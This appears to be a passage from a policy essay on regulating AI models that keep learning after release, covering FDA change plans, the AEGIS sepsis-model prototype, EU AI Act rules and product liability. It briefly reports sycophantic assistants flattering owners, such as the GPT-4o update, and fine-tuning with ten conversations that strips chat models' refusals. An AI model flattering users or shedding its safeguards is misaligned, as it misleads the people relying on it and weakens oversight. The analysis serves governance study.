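A plan could in principle cover a model that changes automatically and differs from patient to patient, but medical devices rarely work this way. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers generally lock their models once they are on sale. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices.

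AEGIS is a prototype that turns the criteria in such a plan into software. In a test with a model that predicts sepsis, the first version caught 72.3% of cases and served as the fixed reference for later ones. After several rounds of retraining, one version caught 70.2%, which was above the safety minimum but more than the permitted 1.5 points below the reference, so AEGIS referred it to clinicians. When the researchers corrupted the training data and the figure fell to 42.8%, AEGIS rejected the new version. However, it had approved an intermediate version at 69.7%, so it did not treat small drops consistently even though the decision was automated. All these decisions relied on records of which patients had sepsis, and a phone has no comparable record of which answers were honest.

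### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling one, the provider (normally the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

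Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This includes changes the system makes automatically to how it works, according to Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A description as broad as "the model will adapt to its user" would cover almost any change, but it would be impossible to list every change that could occur.

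Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take measures against any that remain. An assistant that agrees with its owner, makes the owner more confident and then learns from the owner's approval would arguably fit this description, if it were a high-risk system.

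None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm VdA list the new dates, and National Law Review confirms that medical devices fall under the later deadline.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
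| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems sold separately | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Even after 2027, most phone assistants will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. These rules cover particular uses, and the 2026 regulation makes clear that software intended only for user assistance or convenience does not count as a safety component of a product. An assistant sold for screening job applicants would be covered.

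The new ban on certain images may matter sooner. It covers systems that were not designed to make them if they foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training as one possible safeguard. If a developer adds a learning feature that predictably weakens an image generator's refusals, the developer may struggle to argue that refusal training was enough. The ban took effect only on 2 December, so its application to this situation is not yet settled.

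### Changing a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies such a model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's criticism that some methods change a model's behaviour substantially with very little computing.

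On-device learning falls far below this threshold. If a developer trained a phone model on 10 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on about 3.3 trillion more to reach the threshold, since later training takes roughly the same computing per token. An owner's phone might train on a million, less than a three-millionth of that amount. But the amount of computing behind a change is a poor guide to its effect on alignment. Qi and colleagues needed only ten conversations to make two chat models comply with most harmful requests.

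The original developer's duties may be light too. The Act requires extra risk assessment for models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 3 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²³ operations, about a fiftieth of that threshold.

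### Who would answer for a changed assistant?

The answer probably depends on who set up the learning.

If a developer sells an assistant with a built-in learning feature, and the owner simply uses it, the developer has the most responsibility because it chose what the model learns from and which limits apply. The owner supplied the data but may have had no way to predict the result.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. A phone maker that added nightly training to another company's high-risk system could therefore become responsible for the retrained system, unless the original provider had already planned for that training. Article 25 doesn't settle who is responsible for an ordinary assistant, which is not high-risk.

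An owner who uses a separate training tool to remove the model's refusals makes a change the developer did not plan. The Act mostly regulates businesses and public bodies, and its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But Article 25 also mentions any "other third-party", so it is unclear whether a private owner could take on a provider's duties.

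If someone is harmed, liability law matters more than the AI Act. The EU's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if the cause was software still under its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable instead.

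The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover savings lost on a bad business plan that a sycophantic assistant praised. An injured owner might struggle to show which version of the model gave the harmful answer, particularly if the phone overwrites its adapter every night. Keeping old versions would help, but with some loss of privacy.

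### Does advance approval suit an open-ended assistant?

The first argument for advance approval is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without change plans, regulatory delays could keep useful improvements from patients. For assistants, no regulator could review ten million personal models each night, so the choice is between general rules approved in advance and no review.

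With a plan, the developer also commits to its tests before seeing the results. For OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, an FDA-style impact assessment would have covered how the separate changes affected one another, which OpenAI later identified as the source of the problem. Still, a plan can't make up for a missing test. The update would have passed if OpenAI had planned to judge it by thumbs ratings and A/B results.

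The strongest objection is that an assistant has no narrow purpose. A patient monitor has to recognise instability, and its maker can count the emergencies it misses. An assistant may draft a letter, discuss an illness and criticise a business plan on the same day. Its developer can't list everything it might learn. Assistants are also often allowed to learn so that they gain new abilities, the kind of change that would force a device maker to apply again.

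The taxonomy by Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi helps separate what a developer can describe in advance from what it can't. They classify 48 methods of changing a trained model by six features. For an assistant that trains an adapter every night, the description might be:

| Feature | Nightly adapter |
|---|---|
| What changes | Added weights |
| Purpose | Personalisation |
| Data | The owner's messages and reactions |
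| How long the change lasts | It builds up, with or without a limit |
| How much of the model changes | A removable part |
| Type of model | Large language model |

A developer could complete this table before selling any phones, but the same description would fit an assistant that had learned its owner's writing style and one that had learned to flatter its owner. The taxonomy doesn't determine whether a change is legally substantial. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi say that this depends on the system's purpose, risks and effects. The taxonomy's most useful distinction for a regulator is probably between changes that build up within a limit and those that build up without one.

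Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue more broadly in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) that oversight of a model at release becomes less effective as more of a system's abilities come from what happens afterwards. Continual learning is one of their examples. In addition to testing the model, they recommend monitoring after release and oversight of the companies, the systems built on the model and the cloud services that run them. Oversight of cloud services would do little for an assistant that both runs and trains on a phone.

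Monitoring has gaps even in medicine. The AEGIS paper cites a review of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse-event database. A gradual decline in a model's performance does not count as an adverse event, so the database can't capture it. An assistant that becomes slightly less honest each month would be just as easy to miss.

Advance approval could still work for an assistant that is allowed to learn only a few things. A developer might let the adapter learn a user's vocabulary, tone and preferred response length, but cap how far the adapted model can drift from the released one and require each update to pass tests of refusals and honesty before use. The regulator would approve the limits and the tests without seeing the personal models. An assistant allowed to learn any task from any feedback would be much harder to approve, because nobody could specify in advance which results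 are acceptable.
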